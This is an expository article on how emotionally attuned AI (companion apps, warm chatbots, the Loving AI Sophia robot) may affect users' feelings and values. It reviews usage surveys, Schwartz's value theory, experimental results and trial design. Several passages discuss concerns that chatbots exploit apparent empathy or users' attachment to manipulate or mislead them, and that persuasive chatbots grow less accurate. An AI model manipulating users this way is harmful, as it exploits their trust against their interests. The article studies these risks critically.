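# Effects of emotionally attuned AI on human values and inner experience

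## What emotionally attuned AI is and what it is said to do

Emotionally attuned AI is a conversational system that detects or infers a person's feelings and responds in a way meant to make them feel understood, accepted or loved. It may simply react to the word "sad" in a message, or it may draw on months of stored conversation. The system need not have feelings of its own. Many people feel heard after such conversations. The dispute is over whether feeling heard changes what users value and how they treat others, and whether it leaves them open to influence.

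The first well-known case is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its most famous script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats clients' own words back to them. The program searched each sentence for keywords, took the highest-ranked one, swapped the pronouns and fitted the remainder into a template, so that "my boyfriend made me" came back as "your boyfriend made you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it in private. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University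 in the United States, quotes a user who describes much the same experience with a modern chatbot, saying that AI does not care about the user, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

### Three kinds of system

A few systems are built to evoke love. Their designers choose a feeling they want the person to have and write dialogue meant to produce it. These are mostly research projects with few participants, such as the Loving AI project, which put such dialogue into a humanoid robot.

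Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are commercial products that sell a relationship. Gallagher (2025), in *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction*, defines AI companions as platforms designed to provide companionship and social relationships, with conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Users pick or shape a character and return to it, and the company has a financial reason to keep them coming back.

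General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built to help with almost any task, but they also tend to be warm. Much of the warmth comes from training, because people who rate sample answers tend to prefer friendly ones and developers adjust the model towards those preferences. The "meant to" in the definition applies most loosely to these chatbots, since a person who asks for help with a difficult email may get sympathy without having looked for it. They also overlap with companion apps. Among the American users in the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

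Most emotional use seems to happen on general chatbots, so anyone who looks only at products that advertise companionship will miss most of it. Among people the Imagining the Digital Future Center counts as companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The gap is wide, but these figures cover use for any purpose and so don't show where the intimate conversations happened. In Britain, too, only a small minority of regular users talk to AI characters on companion apps and websites, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

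### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend heavily on what a survey counts. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Most of these companion users did not rate the relationship very highly, and a medium rating was the most common in most countries. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

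Other surveys of young people have found similar rates. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they opened up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members. A poll with a broader question found a higher share. Nearly half of respondents aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

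The most useful figures for adults are British because they separate occasional from frequent use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, surveyed 2,028 people matched to the census. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% who did so daily. Worries about heavy use concern the daily users. The Oxford Internet Institute found that 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support. In a May 2026 YouGov survey in Australia, 15% said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot.

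In the Elon survey, 27% of American adult internet users counted as companion users, but having used a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify. Among these companion users, a fifth had turned to AI when lonely (roughly 5% of all adult internet users), 9% had used it for romantic chat (roughly 2%), and 31% considered their chatbot a friend (about 8%).

### What can change: a state, a priority or a lasting order

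A conversation that makes someone feel loved might change the person in several ways, and evidence for one kind of change is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Feelings such as warmth, calm and a sense of acceptance change most quickly. They may last minutes or hours, and researchers mostly learn about them by asking people how they feel.

Value priorities are the relative weight a person gives to different values in a particular judgment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) describe someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city while their partner prefers to stay. On the evening of the decision, the weight this person gives to advancement relative to the relationship can shift with the conversation they had beforehand. Their value hierarchy, the lasting order of what matters to them, normally changes over years. A brief shift in priorities can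 still have lasting results if the person takes the job that evening.

Values also differ from beliefs, which concern what is true, and from preferences, which concern what a person picks over something else. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) insist on this distinction in *AI and My Values*. It matters here because a chatbot could talk a user into a false belief or a purchase without changing the user's values.

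Most of the research on this question measures values with a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as broad goals that hold across situations and guide a person's choices, and he stresses that people rank them against one another. Schwartz (2022) sets ten values around a circle. Neighbours on the circle are compatible. Values on opposite sides conflict, in the sense that a single act which serves one tends to work against the other. The ten fall into four groups:

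| Group | What it emphasises | Values | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, readiness for new experience | Self-direction, stimulation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests and success | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction, avoiding change | Security, conformity, tradition | Social |
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others and of nature | Benevolence, universalism | Social |

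Hedonism, the tenth value, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement. The personal half of the circle of values governs how people pursue their own interests, and the social half governs how they relate to others and affect others' interests. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported the 19 values and mostly supported their order. The questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, three for each value, and respondents mark how much each portrait resembles them.

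A shift towards the social half of the circle would not by itself show that AI makes people kinder, because that half also includes obedience and respect for tradition. Within self-transcendence, benevolence concerns the people one is close to, while universalism extends to everyone and to nature. A user could therefore become more devoted to friends without becoming more concerned for strangers.

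The name of that last group is ambiguous, because "self-transcendence" has another established use. Late in his life, Abraham Maslow, the American psychologist known for the hierarchy of needs, placed self-transcendence above self-actualisation. He was describing people who look beyond themselves and who have what he called peak experiences, short episodes in which self-concern drops away and the person feels joined to something larger. An episode of this kind is a self-transcendent state. Schwartz's self-transcendence values are things a person holds important, so finding the state in a study does not by itself show that the person holds the values. Someone can have an overwhelming experience of love and still rank power first the next day, and a nurse can put the welfare of others first for forty years without having such an episode.

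### How a trial separates cause from coincidence

Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, chatbots may affect their social lives, or something else may cause both. The researchers Gault quotes say their findings don't show which explanation is right. A randomised trial can distinguish between them because researchers assign participants at random to a treatment or control group. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in loneliness and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

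Comparing a loving chatbot with a neutral one tests the effect of its warmth. If the control group does nothing instead, any benefit might come from the pleasure of conversation. Randomisation does not prevent demand effects, in which participants who sense that the experimenters hope for more compassion may report more of it. To limit this, participants in the control group need to expect as much benefit from their treatment as the other group does.

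To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them into an effect size, usually *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 200 American adults either to talk through a dilemma with a chatbot acting as a thinking partner or to read fixed AI-generated text. Straight afterwards, one of the chatbot groups had moved 0.43 points further towards the personal half of Schwartz's circle than the control group had. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation implied by their figures, about 0.84 points, gives a *d* of 0.51. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of that chatbot group scored higher than about 69% of the control group.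 *d* does not measure how long an effect lasts, and in this trial the shift had almost gone by the next task.

### The hopeful claim and the fearful claim

The hopeful claim is that feeling loved makes people kinder. For this to happen, the conversation must produce the feeling, the feeling must loosen self-concern, the person's priorities must move towards the welfare of others, and the person must then do something for somebody. Schwartz's theory of values gives the claim some support. Schwartz and colleagues hold that the values they associate with growth are more likely to motivate people who are free of anxiety. These values include benevolence and universalism, so if feeling accepted lowers anxiety, it should make people more likely to act on them. But they also include hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, so a person who feels safe and loved might as easily pursue their own enjoyment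 as the welfare of others.

One fear is that people who feel loved by an AI are easier to manipulate. *AI-Human Romances Are Flourishing* (Chow, 2023) reported on chatbots that professed love for their users and on the risk of emotional manipulation. Yun and colleagues call the danger "weaponized empathy", meaning that a system uses its appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect. In their study, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then examined its account of their values, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. This supports the idea that people will credit AI with understanding, but the study did not try to misdirect anyone, so it leaves open whether AI could use that belief to manipulate them.

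There is good evidence that chatbots can change people's views, but less evidence that warmth causes the change. In the political experiments AISI describes, the most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with checkable facts, which also made the chatbots' claims less accurate. Rahman and colleagues cite a trial by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot set up to shift moral judgments did shift them for two weeks, though participants found it no more likeable than a neutral one. Chatbots can therefore influence people without special warmth, and fears about emotionally attuned AI need evidence that warmth adds to that influence.

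Emotionally attuned AI is most likely to influence its users through attachment. When Character.AI went down in June 2025, posts in a Reddit community of its users rose to more than thirty times the usual hourly number. AISI found that many posts during such outages described anxiety, restlessness and other signs of withdrawal. A person who dreads losing a companion may be reluctant to refuse it, but this is an inference, since people who post during an outage are not a representative sample of users.

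Both claims could be true. A chatbot might make its user kinder because the user does whatever it suggests, and the kindness would then last only as long as the suggestions stayed kind. To test the claims separately, a trial would need four groups, one for each combination of a warm or neutral chatbot that does or does not push users towards some choice. It would also need to measure whether participants give up something to help a stranger some days later, when the chatbot has never mentioned that stranger, and how often they go along with a suggestion that is false or against their interests.

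If the hopeful claim is right, warmth raises the first outcome even when the chatbot doesn't argue for any choice. If the fearful claim is right, warmth raises the second outcome, and people make more selfish choices when a warm chatbot argues for them than when a neutral one makes the same argument. People in the warm groups may also report feeling loved but behave no differently from everyone else.

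## Building a system to evoke love and testing whether people feel it

The Loving AI project, which ran its experiments in 2017 and 2018, is the clearest case of researchers trying to make a machine evoke love. They used Sophia, a humanoid robot with a motor-driven rubber face, made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. The project partnered with the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that studies consciousness, and the OpenCog Foundation, which develops open-source AI software.

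The psychologist Julia Mossbridge led the project with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Her reasoning, in *Building What We Struggle to Be* (Mossbridge, 2017), was that people are not very good at unconditional love, so perhaps a machine could give them the experience of receiving it. In *Loving AI*, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) imagined that everyone would eventually have one or more robot or avatar companions, which would offer love and understanding through the day and guide their owners towards self-actualisation, the stage just below self-transcendence in Maslow's hierarchy. They expected these people to feel better and to devote more attention to activities that benefit others. The experiments tested only the first step, whether a short conversation makes people feel more loving.

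### How the robot chose its words and expressions

Sophia asked people about emotions and consciousness and led them through meditation, deep listening and eye-gazing. The team chose these practices because people had reported reaching self-transcendent states through them, usually with a teacher sitting opposite. In *LovingAI*, Griggs describes writing robot dialogue that was meant to express unconditional love and was based on a model of human development she had co-created.

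Google's speech recognition turned the participant's words into text. In the first experiment, a program written with ChatScript, a tool for scripting chatbots, then chose a reply and decided which practice to offer. The second experiment used OpenPsi, a system that selects actions by weighing goals. Each goal has an urge level, a number showing how much it matters at that moment, and the developers write rules of this form:

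Context + Action → Goal satisfaction

The context is what the participant has just said or shown, and the action is something the robot can say or do with its face. The software looks for the action that best satisfies the goals with the strongest urges. Suppose that putting the person at ease has an urge of 0.8 and starting a meditation has an urge of 0.5. If the person says they have never meditated and feel silly, the robot reassures them before starting the meditation, because putting them at ease has the stronger urge. Once the person relaxes, that urge falls and the meditation can begin. The robot's words, sounds and facial movements all came from a prepared set. OpenPsi grew out of MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's software version of a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner, but an urge in this system is only a number used to rank goals.

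The robot also copied people's facial expressions. The team hoped this would make participants feel understood, perhaps by stimulating mirror neurons, brain cells that some researchers link to empathy, but did not test that explanation. In experiment 1, a camera in Sophia's chest tracked the participant's face, and the robot immediately reproduced its movements, including blinks and closed eyes. In experiment 2, a neural network classified the participant's expression as happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised or neutral. The robot then showed a preset expression of the strongest emotion at a matching intensity, peaking about two seconds later, but did not copy blinks or closed eyes.

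None of this required the software to understand what a person meant. Goertzel thought people could feel seen even when the AI had not fully grasped their experience. He also thought they would feel more accepted by a robot than by other people, who often seem to be judging them.

### The pilot and the eight-minute silence

Ten people took part in a pilot in Hong Kong in the week of 4 September 2017. Each wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat, answered questions about love, mood and resilience, talked to Sophia for 10 to 15 minutes while a videographer filmed, then answered the same questions again. On average they reported more love afterwards, especially towards robots, and a more pleasant mood. Mossbridge adds that every participant's heart rate fell. One man had written "AI IS FAKE" on his questionnaire beforehand and said afterwards that he felt disconnected from the robot,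 yet his love ratings also rose. Goertzel and colleagues called the results preliminary and inconclusive because the group was tiny and there were no matched controls.

The most striking session was partly an accident. On the last day, Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, noticed from the transcript that nobody had spoken for eight minutes. The program should have gone on to its next instruction after a set pause. He refreshed the browser page that controlled the robot, but nothing happened, so he looked through the window in the door. The participant was sitting with his eyes closed, looking serene, and Sophia's eyes were closed too. The team had programmed the robot to mirror blinks the night before, and the software was treating his closed eyes as one long blink. After some hesitation, they prompted the robot to continue. The participant later said that his experience had been transcendent.

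Monroe suspected that the experience would have been less profound if the program had worked. If he was right, the loving dialogue may have mattered less than a long silence in company. Mossbridge (2018), in *IONS at the Science of Consciousness Conference*, says that after the silence the robot kept talking despite commands to end the session. She connects the episode with her idea that consciousness emerges from loving relationships. A software fault is a simpler explanation. Monroe recalled no further problems with the pauses.

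Mossbridge also thought that blink mirroring had deepened the connection, because the last three participants, the only ones who had it, described the strongest bond. Three people on one day are not enough to show that, because they may have been more open to the exercise than earlier participants, or the team may have become better at running the sessions by then.

### What the two experiments found

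*Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues for a 2018 machine-learning conference, reports the results of the full experiments. In experiment 1, 26 people talked to the robot Sophia for about 15 minutes. In experiment 2, 35 people talked for 25 minutes either with Sophia, with an animated avatar that had a face and a voice, or with a voice alone while facing a blank laptop screen.

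| Measure, before to after or during the session | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Rose (p < 0.002) | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | Rose (p < 0.02) | Rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | Rose (p < 0.005) | No clear change |
| Arousal | No clear change | No clear change |
| Heart-rate variability | Rose (p < 0.02) | Not reported |
| Anger in the face | Not reported | Fell (p < 0.000002) |
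| Disgust in the face | Not reported | Fell (p < 0.03) |
| Fear in the face | Not reported | No clear change |
| Sadness in the face | Not reported | Rose (p < 0.005) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if nothing had really changed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, but the p-value does not measure the size of the change. The published results give p-values for the love ratings but not the average number of points gained, so readers cannot tell how much more loving participants felt.

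The pilot's ten participants are probably among the 26 in experiment 1, although no published account confirms it. Both studies began in September 2017, involved Hong Kong Polytechnic University and used the same model of chest strap and the same mood questionnaire. Goertzel and colleagues had also said a later academic paper would cover the pilot along with larger studies. However, Mossbridge says the pilot participants were unpaid, whereas the payment in experiment 1 was 40 Hong Kong dollars, according to a leftover passage in the file of the 2018 paper. It is safest not to count the pilot as separate evidence. The same passage lists 36 participants for experiment 2, so one person may have dropped out of the analysis.

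The "unconditional love" score also needs careful interpretation. It covered feelings towards other people, animals and inanimate objects, including robots and avatars, so someone who had just enjoyed talking to Sophia could score higher by feeling fonder of Sophia. In the pilot, the increase was most marked for love of robots. The hopeful claim depends on people becoming more loving towards strangers, and someone who becomes fond of a robot has not necessarily done so.

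### What else could have raised the ratings

Everyone in these experiments talked with the AI, so the researchers had no comparison group. Participants also spent 15 or 25 minutes away from their work, did relaxation exercises and met a famous robot, any of which might make a person feel warmer. Meditation is an especially hard explanation to dismiss, because the team chose the exercises for their reputation for producing these states.

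The heart measurements have the same weakness. Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. Mossbridge and colleagues measured it by the standard deviation of the intervals and the strength of their slow rhythms, and took the increase in both as a sign that mental effort had fallen. Slow breathing also increases both, and meditators usually breathe slowly. Heart rate, too, often falls when someone who has hurried to an appointment sits still for fifteen minutes. The measurements suggest that participants relaxed, but people can relax without feeling love.

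Demand effects probably influenced the ratings. The team did not tell participants that love was the aim, but the questionnaire asked about love just before and just after the conversation. After gazing into a kindly robot's eyes, a participant could easily guess which answer would please. Goertzel and colleagues took some comfort from the lack of change in arousal, reasoning that people who wanted to please would have moved every answer in a positive direction. This is only slightly reassuring, because someone trying to be helpful after a meditation has good reason to report more love but no particular reason to report a change in arousal. In the later paper, the team predicted that arousal would fall and reported that this hypothesis was not confirmed.

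People also make allowances for robots. A reporter for Quartz watched Sophia lead a public meditation in Hong Kong and found it "a little hokey", but was surprised by how warmly visitors treated the robot when its answers were off topic. Nick Enfield, a linguist who watched parts of the conversations, said people let awkward remarks pass because they know they are talking to a machine. People could be just as lenient when answering a questionnaire about the machine. This leniency may also explain why three participants whose sessions the team released on video reported more love even though each conversation contained obvious errors.

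### What a computer can read in a face

Mossbridge and colleagues ran the emotion classifier on participants' faces during experiment 2. In response to doubts about self-report, they argued that its readings gave objective support to the ratings.

The classifier had been trained on two sets of pictures. One contained 593 sequences in which a face moves from neutral to a full expression, and the other contained 28,709 labelled faces found through Google Image Search. The classifier chose the right emotion for 63% of the pictures held back from training, and did best on happy faces. Random guessing among seven equally common emotions would be right about 14% of the time.

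Random errors would mostly hide real changes, but systematic errors are more worrying because they can create false ones. People who meditate relax their brows and lower their eyelids. A classifier trained on vivid expressions might read a relaxed brow as less anger and drooping eyelids as more sadness, which is the pattern the team found. But the readings might equally be correct. People sometimes well up when they are moved, and participants who scored higher on sadness and lower on happiness when they opened their eyes after the second meditation also reported larger increases in love. The classifier cannot distinguish a moved face from a sleepy one, and the team's original hypotheses did not mention sadness. Asking human judges to rate the videos without knowing when in the session each clip came from would have helped.

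### Comparing the robot, the avatar and the voice

The voice-only group was the closest to a control group in experiment 2. Unconditional love rose significantly in the robot group (p < 0.05) and almost significantly in the avatar group (p < 0.07), but hardly changed in the voice-only group. Mossbridge and colleagues concluded that the effects in the robot and avatar groups came from the technology itself and not from biased answers or the experimenters' manner.

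That conclusion needs a direct comparison between the groups, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two barely differ. In an invented example, one group gains 0.5 points and another gains 0.2, each with a standard error (the uncertainty in the average) of 0.22. The first gain is 2.3 times its standard error, which is significant, and the second is only 0.9 times, which is not. But the difference between the gains is 0.3, about the same as its own standard error of 0.31 (0.22 × √2), so it could easily be due to chance.

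The paper's p-values are consistent with groups of about 14 people for the robot, 11 for the avatar and 10 for the voice. With groups this small, the experiment would probably miss a true difference between seeing a face and hearing only a voice unless it exceeded one standard deviation. Even a real difference could reflect demand effects, because a famous robot that returns people's gaze may create stronger expectations than a voice from a blank screen.

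The team's finding about mirroring has a further problem. They measured how closely the robot or avatar's face followed the participant's for each of the seven emotions, and used the seven figures to predict how much pleasanter each person's mood became. The model had an r² of 0.676, meaning that it accounted for about 68% of the variation in mood change. But a model with many predictors fits a small sample quite well even when the predictors are useless. With *k* irrelevant predictors and *n* people, the average r² is:

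*k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

The reported p-value is consistent with an analysis of 23 people. In a sample that size, seven irrelevant predictors would give an average r² of about 0.32 (7 ÷ 22). The standard adjustment for this lowers the observed r² from 0.68 to about 0.52. The association still looks stronger than chance, and it survived the team's correction for trying four predictions, but it is weaker than it first appears and comes from very few people.

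The model suggests that mood improved more when the robot copied surprise and less when it copied fear. Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia* likewise reports that people found conversations more pleasant when the robot failed to mirror their fear. A frightened person may want to see a calm face, in which case a good companion should know when to stop mirroring. However, participants were not randomly assigned to have their fear copied, so people who were already uneasy may have shown more fear for the robot to copy.

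### Giving a language model a loving character

Most developers would now create a loving companion by training a large language model to answer in character, rather than writing its lines by hand. The model can then reply suitably to things its developers never anticipated. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI shape their assistants' characters this way but publish only part of the method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents an open version and uses it to train 11 characters, including one called "loving", into three small models.

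The researchers began with a constitution, which here means a list of first-person statements describing the character. The loving constitution has ten, including "I consistently speak with kindness, avoiding harshness or judgment". Others are about validating people's feelings, affirming each person's worth, offering hope when a topic is painful, and showing unconditional regard for all beings. For each statement, the researchers wrote five messages that a user might send and had a model write 45 more.

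In the next step, a larger model acts as a teacher. It sees the constitution and answers each message in character, while the small model answers the same message without seeing it. The teacher's reply counts as the chosen answer and the small model's as the rejected one. Training then makes answers like the first more probable and answers like the second less so, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)) ] )

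Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the loving answer becomes ten times more probable and the ordinary answer ten times less probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

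The model then writes about itself, producing 10,000 pieces such as diary entries, letters to an earlier self and encyclopedia-style biographies, along with 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. The researchers train the model further on this material, leaving out the instructions used to generate it, so that the model behaves in character without being prompted to.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that their grandfather is in hospital and does not have long to live. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responds with sympathy and seven numbered pieces of advice, including one about funeral plans. After training, it responds with condolences, an acknowledgement of the burden, and a question about which memories of the grandfather the user treasures most, but no advice. Many people would find the second reply more comforting, though someone who needed to know about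 palliative care would learn more from the first.

The trained character was hard to remove. Maiya and colleagues took a conversation that the original model had started in its ordinary voice, asked the trained model to "tell me more", and checked whether a classifier could recognise the intended character in the reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 across the three models, averaged over all 11 characters. Characters created by written instructions alone were easier to break by asking the model to stop role-playing. The loving constitution also made the models more alike. When the researchers ranked 144 traits by how readily each model expressed them, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

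Maiya and colleagues found that giving models a loving character did not notably reduce their abilities, but their scores include one exception. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, the loving version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47.4%, down from 54.7%. Llama's score hardly changed, and the score of Google's Gemma 3 4B rose slightly. Qwen's score fell almost as far with a character built around blunt honesty and the good of humanity, so warmth was probably not the cause. Developers who train a model to be loving should still check whether it has become less accurate.

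Maiya and colleagues show that a developer can make a model express love reliably, but they did not ask people whether they felt loved. Other AI systems judged whether replies were in character, and all three trained models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

### Meditation with an AI guide and a comparison group

More recent trials of AI-guided meditation have the comparison groups that the Loving AI project lacked, but they measure mindfulness, mood and practice rather than love. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MindfulAgents*, built an app in which one AI component drafts meditations from a framework that expert teachers approve, another talks with the user about how they feel, and a third tailors the session. In a lab study, 13 people tried the full system, a version without the opening conversation, and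 a plain version that played scripts from a library. The full system scored better than the plain one on engagement, self-awareness and stress reduction.

They then ran a four-week trial. For the first two weeks, everyone followed the same course. For the next two, 29 people used the personalised system and 33 used the plain one, as often as they liked. The personalised group completed 425 sessions (about 15 each), and the plain group completed 279 (about eight each). The personalised group's scores on a mindfulness questionnaire also improved more (p = 0.023).

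Mood improved significantly within the personalised group (p = 0.005), but the two groups' changes in mood were almost indistinguishable (p = 0.917). Their changes in anxiety and sleep did not differ significantly either. A rise within a single group therefore proves little, though without a comparison group the researchers might have credited the AI for it, as the Loving AI team did. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from personalisation. The plain group's scripts were also AI-written, so the trial compares a responsive AI guide with an unresponsive one and does not test whether either is better than a recording by a human teacher. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues in which personalised AI meditations were not rated significantly better than sessions made without AI, largely because the model often made things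 up.

Friendliness may help people keep up a practice. *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) began with a single-session experiment with 502 online workers. Participants found it useful to have a chatbot explain mindfulness, but wanted it to be more relaxed and sociable. The researchers turned it into Mindy, a companion with a friendly persona, and tested it for three weeks with 54 people. Those with access to Mindy had an 18% higher rate of starting the daily exercises and a 12% higher rate of finishing them. A second chatbot, which helped people reflect on their practice, made no significant difference to either rate. Because the control group had no information chatbot, the study can't show how much of Mindy's effect came from its friendliness. Testing that would have required another group that got the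 same information in a neutral tone.

### Whether empathy feels weaker with an AI label

Sophia's participants knew they were talking to a machine and could see the gears through the back of its head. Several said this helped, because a robot had no hidden motives and would not judge them. But experiments with written messages suggest that such knowledge is usually a drawback.

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by a person or an AI. Each reply was labeled as coming from a person or an AI, and the label was sometimes false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

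*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but participants rated replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. The gap came mainly from replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care. This is a particular problem for a system meant to evoke love, because people can accept that software has understood a problem and still doubt that it cares.

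Knowing that a reply came from an AI does not always cancel the advantage of its being well written. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht asked people to rate replies to other people's troubles. The raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which was which. But the raters were onlookers, and it is easier to judge a message compassionate than to feel cared for by its author. A single message also differs from months of conversation, during which a user may stop thinking about the fact that the system is an AI. Researchers testing a loving AI should therefore ask participants whether they believe the system understands and cares about them, as well as how they feel.

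### A trial that could show whether the AI evokes love

A better version of the Loving AI experiment would keep the same guided exercises for everyone and assign people at random to four groups.

| Group | Who or what leads the exercises | Does it respond to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Loving robot | Robot with mirroring and adaptive dialogue | Yes |
| Unresponsive robot | The same robot with a fixed script | No |
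| Recorded meditation | A voice recording | No |
| Human guide | A trained person | Yes |

Comparing the loving robot with the unresponsive one would show whether attunement adds anything. The unresponsive robot should still move its face, or people will find it lifeless. It could replay the expressions it made for an earlier participant, so that both groups see a lively face but only one sees its own expressions returned. Comparison with the recording would show how much a robot's physical presence adds to the exercises, and comparison with the human guide would show how the robot differs from the ordinary way of teaching them. Finding no significant difference between the robot and the human would not show that they are equally effective, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how much worse the robot could be and still count as a substitute. Given the accident in the pilot,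 a fifth group that sat in silence with the robot would also be useful.

The researchers should name love for people as the single main outcome beforehand and score it separately from love for robots. They should also ask participants early in the session how much benefit they expect. If the loving robot raises expectations as much as it raises love, demand effects remain a good explanation.

Most of all, the trial needs more people. For two equal groups, the number required in each is approximately:

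*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of *d* = 0.3 is modest but worth knowing about, and the formula for it gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people in each group. Four groups would need 700 people. Experiment 2 had about 25 people who could see a face and 10 who could not, so it had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of that size.

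Researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by measuring love before the session and adjusting for it. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number needed, to about 90 in each group. Two groups would still require about 180 sessions with a robot, each lasting 25 minutes. A trial with chatbots instead of robots could recruit thousands of people online within weeks, but it would lack the eye contact and mirroring that the Loving AI team believed were essential.

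## Testing whether conversations change people's values

The people who talked to Sophia reported more love immediately afterwards, but nobody asked whether helping others had become more important to them than success. Finding out would require measuring their values, then measuring them again after the mood of the conversation had passed.

### How a questionnaire turns ratings into priorities

Schwartz and colleagues' 57 portraits make up the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). *Rethinking vegetarianism* gives an example of the style: "Being very successful is important to him. He likes to impress other people." Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

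Some people agree with nearly every portrait and others with hardly any, so raw ratings are a poor guide to which values someone puts first. Suppose Anna gives the success portraits a 5 and averages 5 across the questionnaire, while Ben gives them a 4 and averages 3. Ben rates success lower than Anna does, but higher relative to his other values. Schwartz therefore recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's average from them. This gives Anna a 0 for success and Ben a +1.

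Centring can make a value appear to weaken even when a person's rating of it hasn't changed. Suppose someone rates all four groups of values at 4, then has a conversation and raises only self-enhancement to 5. If the groups count equally, the average is now 4.25, so self-enhancement scores +0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25. By these scores, the person cares less about other people than before, although their answers about other people are the same. Some researchers criticise centring, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* repeated its tests with raw scores as a check.

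Another problem with measuring the same person several times is that people remember what they answered ten minutes ago. Rahman and colleagues therefore split the PVQ-RR into three sets of 19 portraits, with one portrait per value in each set, and used a new set each time. They first gave all 57 portraits to 100 other people, and scores from each short set correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire. But average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, about as much as the change they later found after a conversation. They varied the order of the sets from person to person so that these differences would not be mistaken for changes in people's values. With so few portraits, they could score only the four broad groups of values, so they could not distinguish devotion to friends (benevolence) from concern for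 strangers (universalism).

The timing of the last measurement matters just as much. Right after a conversation about careers, a portrait of an ambitious man may seem more familiar than it did an hour earlier because careers are on the person's mind. Lasting change is much slower. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 samples of adults and reports moderate to high stability in how people compare with one another on each value, even through potentially life-changing events. A questionnaire given straight after a chat can detect a shift in value priorities, but a later one is needed to show whether the shift lasted.

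### What moved values before chatbots

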